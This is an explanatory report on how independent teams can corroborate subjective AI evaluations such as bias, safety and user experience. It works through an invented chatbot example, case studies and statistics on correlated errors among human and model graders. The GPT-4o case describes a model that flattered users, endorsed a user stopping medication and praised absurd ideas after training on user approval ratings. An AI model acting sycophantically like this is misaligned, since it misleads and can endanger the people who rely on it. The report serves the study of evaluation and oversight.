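# Independent Corroboration of Subjective AI Safety Evaluations

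## What subjective evaluations are and how they are corroborated

A subjective evaluation of an AI system is a test whose results depend on human judgement or on a contestable definition, because no answer key exists. Examples include tests of whether a chatbot leans politically, gives safe advice or is pleasant to deal with. The quality being judged is called the criterion.

An internal team, made up of evaluators from the group that builds or ships the system, usually judges it first. Nobody can check their result against an answer key, so a company that wants to know how far to trust it needs a second opinion. An independent team, whose members do not answer to the builders and choose their own methods, can assess the same system. The second assessment corroborates the first if it could have contradicted it but did not.

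Outside evaluation is a young practice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that it mostly happens when a developer invites or pays for it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their labs, and California passed a law for designating verification organisations, though no company has to hire one. Most attention goes to catastrophic risks, with less given to bias and everyday usefulness.

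### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an electricity supplier plans to put a chatbot on its website. (The company and its figures are invented.) Customers will use it to query bills and change tariffs, but some will also complain about green levies, and some will write late at night because they cannot pay. Before launch, a manager tells the board that the chatbot is politically even-handed. The manager chose this claim and could instead have claimed that the chatbot never discusses politics, which would need a different test.

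The next step is to define "even-handed" in a way that people can check. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme for this from the social sciences. Evaluators start with a background concept, the broad and loose set of meanings that people attach to a word, and narrow it to an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. The supplier's internal team decides that a customer who supports green levies and a customer who opposes them should get replies of similar length, helpfulness and courtesy. This definition leaves out accuracy and whether the chatbot should volunteer the company's own view. Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and affected groups to take part in this step, because without a written definition such choices stay hidden in the scoring procedure, where few outsiders can argue with them.

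Next, the team writes the test set, which is the prompts that the evaluators put to the system. It consists of 200 pairs of messages, each pair raising one topic from two opposing sides, and someone decides which topics to include, in what tone and in what proportion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a real evaluation of this kind, with 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. The topics came mainly from current US politics and every test was a single short exchange, so the evaluation would have missed a slant that emerges only after ten minutes of argument.

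The team also has to fix the configuration it tests, meaning the exact model version, safeguards, tools, interface and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the customer's first message). If it tests with the live system prompt but leaves out the billing database for privacy reasons, it is testing a slightly different chatbot from the one customers will use. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with theirs, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with none. It acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version, components and use that the evaluators examined.

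A language model's replies are partly random, so the team must then choose whether to ask the chatbot each question once or several times. It asks each question once and collects 400 replies.

Two people, called raters, judge the replies pair by pair using a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for reaching a verdict. A company can also use an automated grader, a language model that judges in a rater's place, as Anthropic did. The results depend heavily on how strict the rubric is. Anthropic points out that hardly any model would pass if both replies had to place a word like "although" in the same position, while a check on length alone would miss slanted wording. It chose a rubric between these two extremes.

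The last step is to calculate a summary figure, which depends on how topics are weighted. The chatbot passes on 184 of 200 pairs, so the manager reports 92%. Suppose 160 of the pairs concern tariffs and smart meters, where the chatbot passes 156, and 40 concern climate policy, where it passes 28. Averaging the pass rates for these two groups gives about 84% from the same verdicts. Anthropic weighted its pairs equally and noted that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

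### Questions with and without an answer key

When a customer asks the same chatbot for the standing charge on a particular tariff, two evaluators who mark the reply differently can check the price list to see which of them is wrong. Tests with an answer key still involve judgement. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy on a well-known multiple-choice test by about 5%, and that some of the test's questions were labelled with wrong answers. Evaluators can find and correct such faults, but for abstract qualities, as Wallach and colleagues stress, there are no universally agreed labels to check against.

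The first example is political bias. A customer asks a chatbot whether green levies push up bills, and it gives the amount and adds two sentences on what the levies pay for. One reader sees the addition as useful context, while another sees a company defending a policy. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and in its own results the gap between two models depends heavily on the measure. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 scored almost the same on even-handedness, at 95% and 96%, but 46% and 34% on how often a reply acknowledged opposing views.

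Advice to a distressed person is even harder to evaluate. When a customer writes that their debt is hopeless and there is no point in going on, a chatbot might give a crisis line and offer a payment plan. Whether that reply is safe depends on who the customer is and what happens next, and the evaluator sees neither. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that the consequences of such replies unfold over months, and that the same reply may help one user and harm another.

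Customers seem to be the authority on whether a chatbot is "pleasant and useful", but it is unclear which customers should decide. Anthropic found that human ratings can vary a good deal with the rater's motivation, creativity and ability to spot flaws. The criterion also conflicts with safety, since a chatbot that refuses everything does little harm but is useful to no one. No measurement can determine the right balance between usefulness and safety.

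### Why verdicts vary

When two people disagree about a chatbot's reply, one may have judged carelessly, the rubric may be ambiguous about the case, or they may want different things from a chatbot. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguished these three causes and found all of them in one dataset of 350 conversations that human raters had judged for safety. They used each rater's past verdicts to build a small, readable set of rules that predicted that rater's behaviour, then compared those rules with rules derived from the dataset's reference labels.

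Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their job was to judge only the chatbot's final reply. This is a mistake that better training or quality control should fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The reference labels counted such replies as safe, but the policy did not specify whether deflection was good enough, so the policy needs to be rewritten. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Training cannot remove this difference, so somebody has to deliberate about whose view should count. A majority vote, the usual way of settling disagreements, treats all three situations alike.

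Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between ambiguity and values is blurry, and a study by Jafari and colleagues shows why. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their use of a shared rubric. Their agreement was poor by the usual statistical measures on all eight qualities they scored, and their ratings diverged more on suicide and self-harm than on most other subjects. On one quality, how clearly the reply marked the limits of what an AI can offer, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. This psychiatrist explained in an interview that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies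 a 4, and the first gave 163 of those same replies a 2.

The disagreement reflected both an ambiguous rubric and a clash of values. Adding a sentence to the rubric that required the explicit reminder would have brought the scores together, but only by adopting one psychiatrist's standard. The interviews deserve some caution because people often rationalise their decisions after the fact, but 332 identical scores fit the stated rule closely. Three raters are enough to show that trained, careful experts can disagree this way, but too few to estimate how often they do.

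### Replication and parallel assessment

A second team can check the supplier's 92% in two different ways. The first is replication, which means rerunning the original test with the same 200 pairs, rubric and configuration to see whether the result recurs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among its member AI developers, lists problems that reruns tend to reveal: errors in the original implementation, unexpected sensitivity to small changes of wording, unnoticed biases in the scoring, and effects of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Assessors more often rerun selected results than whole suites, especially results that are surprising or close to a threshold, as 92% would be if the pass mark were 90%. Replication needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, and both are often hard to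 get.

Rerunning an evaluation does not check whether the test itself is valid. In 2023 Anthropic described scoring some of its models on a social bias benchmark that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The team was pleased that some models scored 0, until a colleague who had helped develop the benchmark asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, so a faithful replication would have returned another 0.

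Parallel assessment is a second evaluation of the same system on the same criterion, by a team that has not seen the first team's test set or results. At the electricity supplier, the independent team might draw its questions from old complaint letters, recruit its own raters and get a score of 71%. The company would then know that its 92% depended on choices somebody made, which it could not have learned by rerunning the original test. It would still not know which choices mattered. The independent team's questions may have been harder, its raters stricter or the chatbot a newer version, or the internal team may have miscounted. A replication that produced 92% would rule out a miscount but not the other explanations.

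Keeping the second test secret from developers also addresses a concern raised in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), that developers will build towards an evaluation they can see. The paper considers both independent evaluation and developers' own testing necessary, since developers need tests to guide their work as they build.

Ordinary customer-service systems do get this kind of attention. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval used automated attacks to map how the chatbot responds across six areas, while Guardrails AI simulated realistic customers with prompts that covered the airport's whole knowledge base. The two firms' tests count as a parallel assessment only on the criteria that both judged.

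### The Forum's three functions

The Frontier Model Forum groups the work of outside assessors into three types by what it does for the developer. In confirmation, assessors examine how the developer ran its own evaluation and whether the conclusions follow. They may replicate tests, review the methodology or review the whole argument from evidence to safety claim. In robustness work, assessors test the claim with methods they choose themselves, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, assessors provide expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. For instance, a biosecurity specialist may help design an internal test.

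Robustness is the function that supplies corroboration. Assessors gather new evidence about the system by a different method, and that evidence could contradict the first result. Confirmation can discredit a result or make it more credible as a piece of work, but the result still depends entirely on the developer's own test design. Supplementation improves the first assessment without adding a second. For example, a company that hires an outside psychologist to write its rubric gets a better rubric but still has no second result to compare with its own.

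The Forum was addressing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and expressly excluded general evaluations of model performance. It also describes what its members do or consider doing, and does not offer this as a standard. Applying the scheme to bias and user experience is therefore an extension. The scheme fits bias less well because two teams who test a chatbot by different methods may have adopted different definitions of bias. Their results would then concern different criteria, whether or not they agreed. Assessors who test for weapons assistance by different methods are still looking for roughly the same thing.

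### Degrees of separation

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place evaluators on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (under contract) to third-party (independent of the company). But "in-house" covers two rather different arrangements. At the electricity supplier, the developers who wrote the system prompt might test the chatbot, or the complaints department might test it under a director who has no stake in the launch date.

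Whether the complaints department counts as independent is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum accepts internal assessors for open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessments. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) objects that company self-evaluations may be sophisticated and transparent, but the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity, as when a firm audits its own accounts. Each position seems right for a different audience. If the department chooses its own questions and can report a bad result without going through the developers, it could find that the 92% was wrong, so its agreement gives the board some evidence for the figure. A regulator or customer has less reason to trust that agreement, because both units belong to a company that wants the chatbot to look good.

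A paid contractor brings outside methods and people, on terms that the client usually controls. The market for this work extends well beyond the big AI labs. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed are harder to classify because they have another employer but rely on the developer for access. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this arrangement will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal.

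Unaffiliated outsiders do not have that conflict of interest. They are also far more numerous, have a wider range of expertise, and can react quickly when a problem surfaces. Longpre and colleagues cite an external audit of LinkedIn's Talent Search for gender and racial bias, whose findings complemented the platform's internal evaluations. However, outsiders are less certain of the configuration they are testing. Users of an online service often cannot tell which version they are using, so an outsider who tests the electricity chatbot through the public website may never learn that the company replaced the model halfway through.

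## Why a developer's own team misses problems

A skilled and honest internal team can still approve a chatbot that customers find biased, unsafe or tiresome. This happens partly because of how the team builds its tests and partly because of how people at the company interpret the results.

### Missing tests and shared assumptions

A developer's team often misses a problem because nobody wrote a test for it. Suppose the electricity supplier's team checks its chatbot for political slant but never thinks to check whether it steers customers in debt towards more expensive tariffs. The launch report will contain no bad result about tariffs, and a board member could easily mistake that for evidence that there is no problem.

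General-purpose models make such gaps more likely. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness depends on context, and that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of the contexts where people will use it. Companies that build the model into their products are closer to the users and can test for more specific harms. Language is another obstacle. Longpre (2025) estimates in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that AI systems reach about a billion people in tens of languages, and doubts that in-house teams have a fluent speaker of each.

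A team can also build its own misunderstanding into a test for the right problem. The people who design the product often write the test set and the rubric too, or sit in the same meetings as those who do, so one false belief about users can end up in all three. Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes an AI agent that flags problems with sales orders. The early test scenarios assumed that each problem affects a single order. In practice, staff work across several linked orders, and changing one affects the rest, so the agent could have scored well on a situation that rarely occurs. Research with users exposed the mistake, which adding more scenarios of the same kind would not have done.

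Measures of success can contain false assumptions as well. Another team in Microsoft Design's account aimed for longer conversations, assuming that people stay with a chatbot they like. Interviews and observation linked the longer conversations to confusion, with people rephrasing the same question and unable to work out how to leave. The team switched to measuring whether users completed their task, and repeat queries soon fell by nearly a third. These are a company's anecdotes about unnamed teams, so they show how the mechanism works but not how common it is.

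### Tuning to the tests

Developers run their tests, fix what fails and run them again. After enough rounds the system passes, partly because it has improved and partly because the team kept whatever changes suited those questions. Suppose the supplier's chatbot began at 70% on its 200 pairs of messages, and the developers rewrote the system prompt a dozen times, keeping each version that scored higher. Choosing versions by score favours lucky ones, so some of the gain would be luck, and the final 92% would probably overstate how well the chatbot would do on 200 new pairs, even though nobody cheated.

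The problem is worse when a company trains and evaluates a system on the same signal. Microsoft Design warns that data on user behaviour is often used for both. If developers train a chatbot to earn approving clicks and then judge it by how many it earns, a good score is evidence that the training worked, but only weak evidence that the chatbot deserved the approval.

### Testers who differ from users

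Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that in-house red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, are mostly adult technical professionals and look for failures they can imagine happening to themselves. A security researcher may spot manipulation in a message that a child would take for ordinary conversation.

Testers may also use different software from everyone else, which contributed to a run of user-experience failures in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes users' complaints that the company's programming assistant had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first did not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its evaluations. It eventually traced them to three separate changes.

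On March 4, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The team had measured the effect roughly correctly but misjudged how much users would mind.

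A bug introduced on March 26 caused Anthropic's software to clear the assistant's old reasoning too often. The software was meant to clear it once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept doing so at every later turn. The assistant continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. An experiment that ran only on internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tried external builds. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

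The last change, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line. Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

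### Launch pressure and favourable figures

A launch date affects how people interpret doubtful results. Suppose that two days before the supplier's launch, a rater remarks that the chatbot seems curt with customers who mention debt. A delay would certainly hurt the company, and immediately, while the harm from the chatbot is uncertain and would fall on somebody else. Without anyone lying, the team may start to demand proof that there is a problem, when earlier it would have asked for proof that there wasn't. Williams and Scurrell go further and argue that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, and so put less effort into finding failures.

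In meetings, scores also tend to carry more weight than a colleague's unease. A manager can put a preference score on a slide and compare it with last month's, but cannot do much with a colleague's feeling that the new version is a bit off. The colleague has to justify the feeling, while few people ask whether the score measures the right thing. This is a mistake when no test covers the quality in question, because the feeling may then be the only evidence available.

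### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's replies, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that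 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared test sets before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mainly direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

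OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model felt slightly off. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless that discussion never reached the formal review.

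They agree that OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and its own experts' subjective doubts, and that it launched because users in the trial had responded well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that those users were also more likely to come back daily, a figure the product team watched closely.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted alarming replies from the chatbot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports of it endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication and praising a deliberately absurd business idea. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in March, was one that OpenAI's chief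 executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

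OpenAI's own account clearly shows the missing test and the preference for figures over unease. The case also resembles tuning to a test, because thumbs ratings helped train the model and were among the measures in the A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well in those tests. The evidence for launch pressure is weaker. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing that spring, but OpenAI does not attribute its decision to haste.

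Ordinary users in the trial liked the update, and the specialists who disliked it were right, so the case does not fit the idea that insiders fail because they are unlike the users. An outside team that had only asked more users for their first impressions might well have approved the update too. The warning came from inside the company, but no company rule allowed such a warning to stop a launch.

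### Twitter's image cropper, 2020 to 2021

In an older case, Twitter's team tested for the right problem and still missed it. In 2018 Twitter began cropping photo previews with a model that predicted where people would look first and centred the crop on that point. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company had checked the model for bias before adopting it. The team put two faces from different groups into one image and recorded which face the model chose. It did this 200 times for each of four pairings, three by race and one by sex, and found no bias. Twitter did not publish the method at the time, which it later called an oversight.

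In September 2020 users began posting counterexamples. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes two of them. In one, the preview of a video-call picture showed a white user and not his Black colleague. In the other, the preview of a picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell. A few pictures cannot establish a pattern, so Twitter ran a larger study. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos for each comparison. Twitter's summary of the study, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), reports that the model departed from an even split by 8 percentage points in favour of women over men and by 4 points in favour of white over Black people. The racial gap was 7 points among women and 2 among men.

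The small size of the first test could explain much of the difference. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, compared with 1 point for 10,000. If the faces in the original test had produced the same 4-point racial skew, 200 trials would have detected it only about one time in five.

It is unknown whether those faces produced the same skew, and the choice of pictures mattered a great deal. When Yee and colleagues scored each portrait separately instead of side by side, the model's preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that the model favoured high contrast, because lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of their photos. This explanation fits the results of a Twitter user who found a preference for Black faces in 92 trials on plain white backgrounds, but Yee and colleagues call it speculative.

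Users had also complained that Twitter's cropper focused on women's bodies. Twitter checked 100 photos each of men and women and found that about three in every 100 crops missed the head, usually because the model had focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, started from the pictures that had caused the complaints, which were mostly full-length shots of women on red carpets in front of walls covered in logos. The researchers collected 336 similar photos, and the cropper focused on the woman's body in 138 of them, or 41%. Twitter's figure comes from a general set of celebrity photos and the researchers' figure from a set chosen to resemble known failures, so neither is the rate for Twitter as a whole. Both teams thought the model was focusing on lettering and logos, but they differed over how often it happened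 because they had looked at different pictures.

Other outsiders asked questions that the tests for race and sex did not cover. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* looked for class bias and found that the cropper favoured cheap rooms over expensive ones but did the reverse for objects.

Twitter stopped automatically cropping standard-shaped photos in its phone apps. Yee and colleagues had concluded that fairness metrics were not enough, because even a perfectly balanced cropper would take away people's choice about how they appeared. A larger bias test before launch would probably have caught the skew, but not this problem. Yee and colleagues worked for Twitter, and they overturned the company's earlier finding only after the public had complained.

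### The case for internal evaluation

Insiders can see things outsiders cannot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", yet acknowledge that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Assessors who rely on these often cannot tell the exact conditions under which a company ran its tests, or whether it withheld bad results. In a talk whose title suggests otherwise, Longpre praises in-house teams for their expertise and deeper access, and regards their work and outside testing as complementary.

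OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit that no evaluation had flagged despite the company's access to its models. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search, and they found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%.

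OpenAI staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They compared replies from training and found that the reward signal for that personality tended to score replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The creature words had then spread to replies written without the Nerdy personality. An outsider could have counted mentions of goblins in public replies, but would have needed the training records to find the reward signal and the company's authority to remove it.

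Insiders can also act fast once they accept that a problem exists. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, and Anthropic removed its faulty prompt line as soon as a test exposed it. OpenAI took longer to deal with the goblins, which it first measured in November. It retired the Nerdy personality in March, after it had started training the next model.

Williams and Scurrell call self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" because companies have a commercial incentive to launch, their testers share a narrow outlook, and tests before launch cannot detect harms that build up over months of use. They point out that aviation, medicine and financial auditing all require outside scrutiny. They are right if "ensuring" means guaranteeing, but outside evaluation cannot guarantee safety either, and they accept that it does not eliminate risk. If they mean that insiders cannot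 find serious problems, the cases here contradict them, since OpenAI's testers sensed the sycophancy before launch and Twitter's researchers measured the bias in the cropper.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Twitter and Anthropic both had the means to find their faults earlier, but looked hard only after users complained. OpenAI's staff did raise a concern in time, and the company overrode it. Each company had the technical ability to find the problem but lacked either a reason to keep looking or a rule that gave doubts some weight in its decisions. An independent team could supply a reason to keep looking, but so could a company that changed its own procedures.

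These cases cannot show how often internal teams fail, because they became known only when something went wrong in public, and a fault that a team catches before launch usually leaves no public record. Critical findings from outsiders also don't establish whether the internal team missed anything. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every political question with only left-leaning arguments. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. OpenAI's own evaluators might have missed these problems, found them and accepted them, or used a different definition of bias or harm. Measuring how much worse companies do alone would require comparing the share of known faults that internal teams catch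 with the share caught when outsiders test as well, which Williams and Scurrell list as future work.

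## How much a second assessment adds

If an independent team also approves the electricity supplier's chatbot, the board has more reason to think it is acceptable. How much more depends mostly on how often the independent team would approve a bad chatbot that the internal team had approved.

### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. In its odds form, the new odds of a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

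Suppose the board starts with even odds that the chatbot is acceptable. The internal test passes 90% of acceptable chatbots and 30% of unacceptable ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. A pass raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Suppose the independent team's test has the same pass rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the internal test's. A second pass triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

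Now suppose the two teams tend to overlook the same faults, so the independent test also passes 80% of the unacceptable chatbots that passed the internal test. It still passes 90% of the acceptable ones. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raises the odds that the chatbot is acceptable from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. For the board, the probability rises only from 75% after one test to about 77% after two.

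It is easier to see why by following 200 chatbots, half of them acceptable, through the tests.

| Stage | Acceptable chatbots left | Unacceptable chatbots left | Share acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After the internal test | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| After both tests, unrelated mistakes | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| After both tests, mostly shared mistakes | 81 | 24 | 77% |

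The internal test lets through 30 of 100 unacceptable chatbots. The independent team's test stops 21 of those 30 if its mistakes are unrelated to the internal team's, but only six if the mistakes are mostly the same. The independent team's overall accuracy would not show this difference, because its test could reject 70 of the 100 either way. If the mistakes overlap, the internal team had already rejected 64 of those 70.

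At the extreme, an exact replication passes every chatbot that the original test passed, good or bad. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 75% unless the rerun exposes a mistake in the original.

Shared mistakes also weaken a dissenting result. If the independent test fails a chatbot that the internal test passed, the probability that the chatbot is safe drops from 75% to 30% when the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, but only to 60% when they overlap as in the example. With that overlap, the independent test misses most of the unsafe chatbots that the internal test missed, so 9 in 15 of its dissents are false alarms.

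The board will rarely know these percentages. It would need a set of chatbots already known to be acceptable or unacceptable to measure them, which for a subjective criterion amounts to an answer key. It can still ask what kind of unacceptable chatbot would pass both tests.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

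p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the example, both rates are 30%, so 9% of unacceptable chatbots would pass both tests if the errors were unrelated. For 24% to pass both, the correlation has to be about 0.71.

A very different second test can add little if it is also cruder, because error rates appear in both terms. Suppose the supplier found a team whose errors had a correlation of only 0.3 with the internal team's, but whose test passed half of all unacceptable chatbots. About 22% of unacceptable chatbots would still pass both tests.

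### The effective number of judgements

A company may hope to make up for shared errors by collecting more judgements. Suppose n raters score the same reply, each score has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of every pair of raters have correlation r. The average of the scores then has an error variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). If the errors were unrelated, it would be σ²/n. The average is therefore only as precise as an average of

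n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated judgements, which is called the effective number. Ten judgements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand raters with that correlation would be worth slightly less than two. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would make the original ten worth 3.6.

Asking one automated grader the same question repeatedly adds very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of copies of a single Qwen3 model. With the smallest of these models, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time. Juries of MiniMax models had lower correlations, between 0.66 and 0.71, but five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth only about 1.3 independent votes.

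The formula describes only random error around an average, so it does not account for bias that all the raters share. If all ten raters misread the rubric and score every reply a point too high, their average will be a point too high, even if their remaining errors are unrelated.

It also relies on correlations between pairs of judges, which do not determine how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general, and an example with two panels of three judges shows how it happens. Every judge is wrong half the time. In the first panel, all three judges are wrong on a quarter of the cases, and a different judge alone is wrong on each remaining quarter. In the second, no judge is wrong on a quarter of the cases, and a different pair is wrong on each remaining quarter. The correlation between every pair's errors is zero in both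 panels, but the first panel is unanimously wrong a quarter of the time and the second never is.

### Shared errors among language models

These formulas matter because companies often use language models as automated graders. If the supplier's internal team and the independent team both do so, their results may share errors even if the teams have never met. Hiring a team that uses a different developer's model seems like a solution, and researchers have tested how well it works.

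Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Two accurate models agree on most questions by being correct, so they left out questions that either model got right. Their data came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

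After the researchers allowed for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A company that picks the best available grader from each of two developers may therefore get graders that share more errors than it expects.

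Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to a subjective evaluation. They asked 20 models to rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, then compared the ratings with human ones for 450 CV-job pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

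Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so their raw rate of agreement is misleading. The researchers subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone and divided the remainder by its maximum possible value. Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. They also used the probability each model gave to every answer, so two models that narrowly preferred different options did not count as complete opposites.

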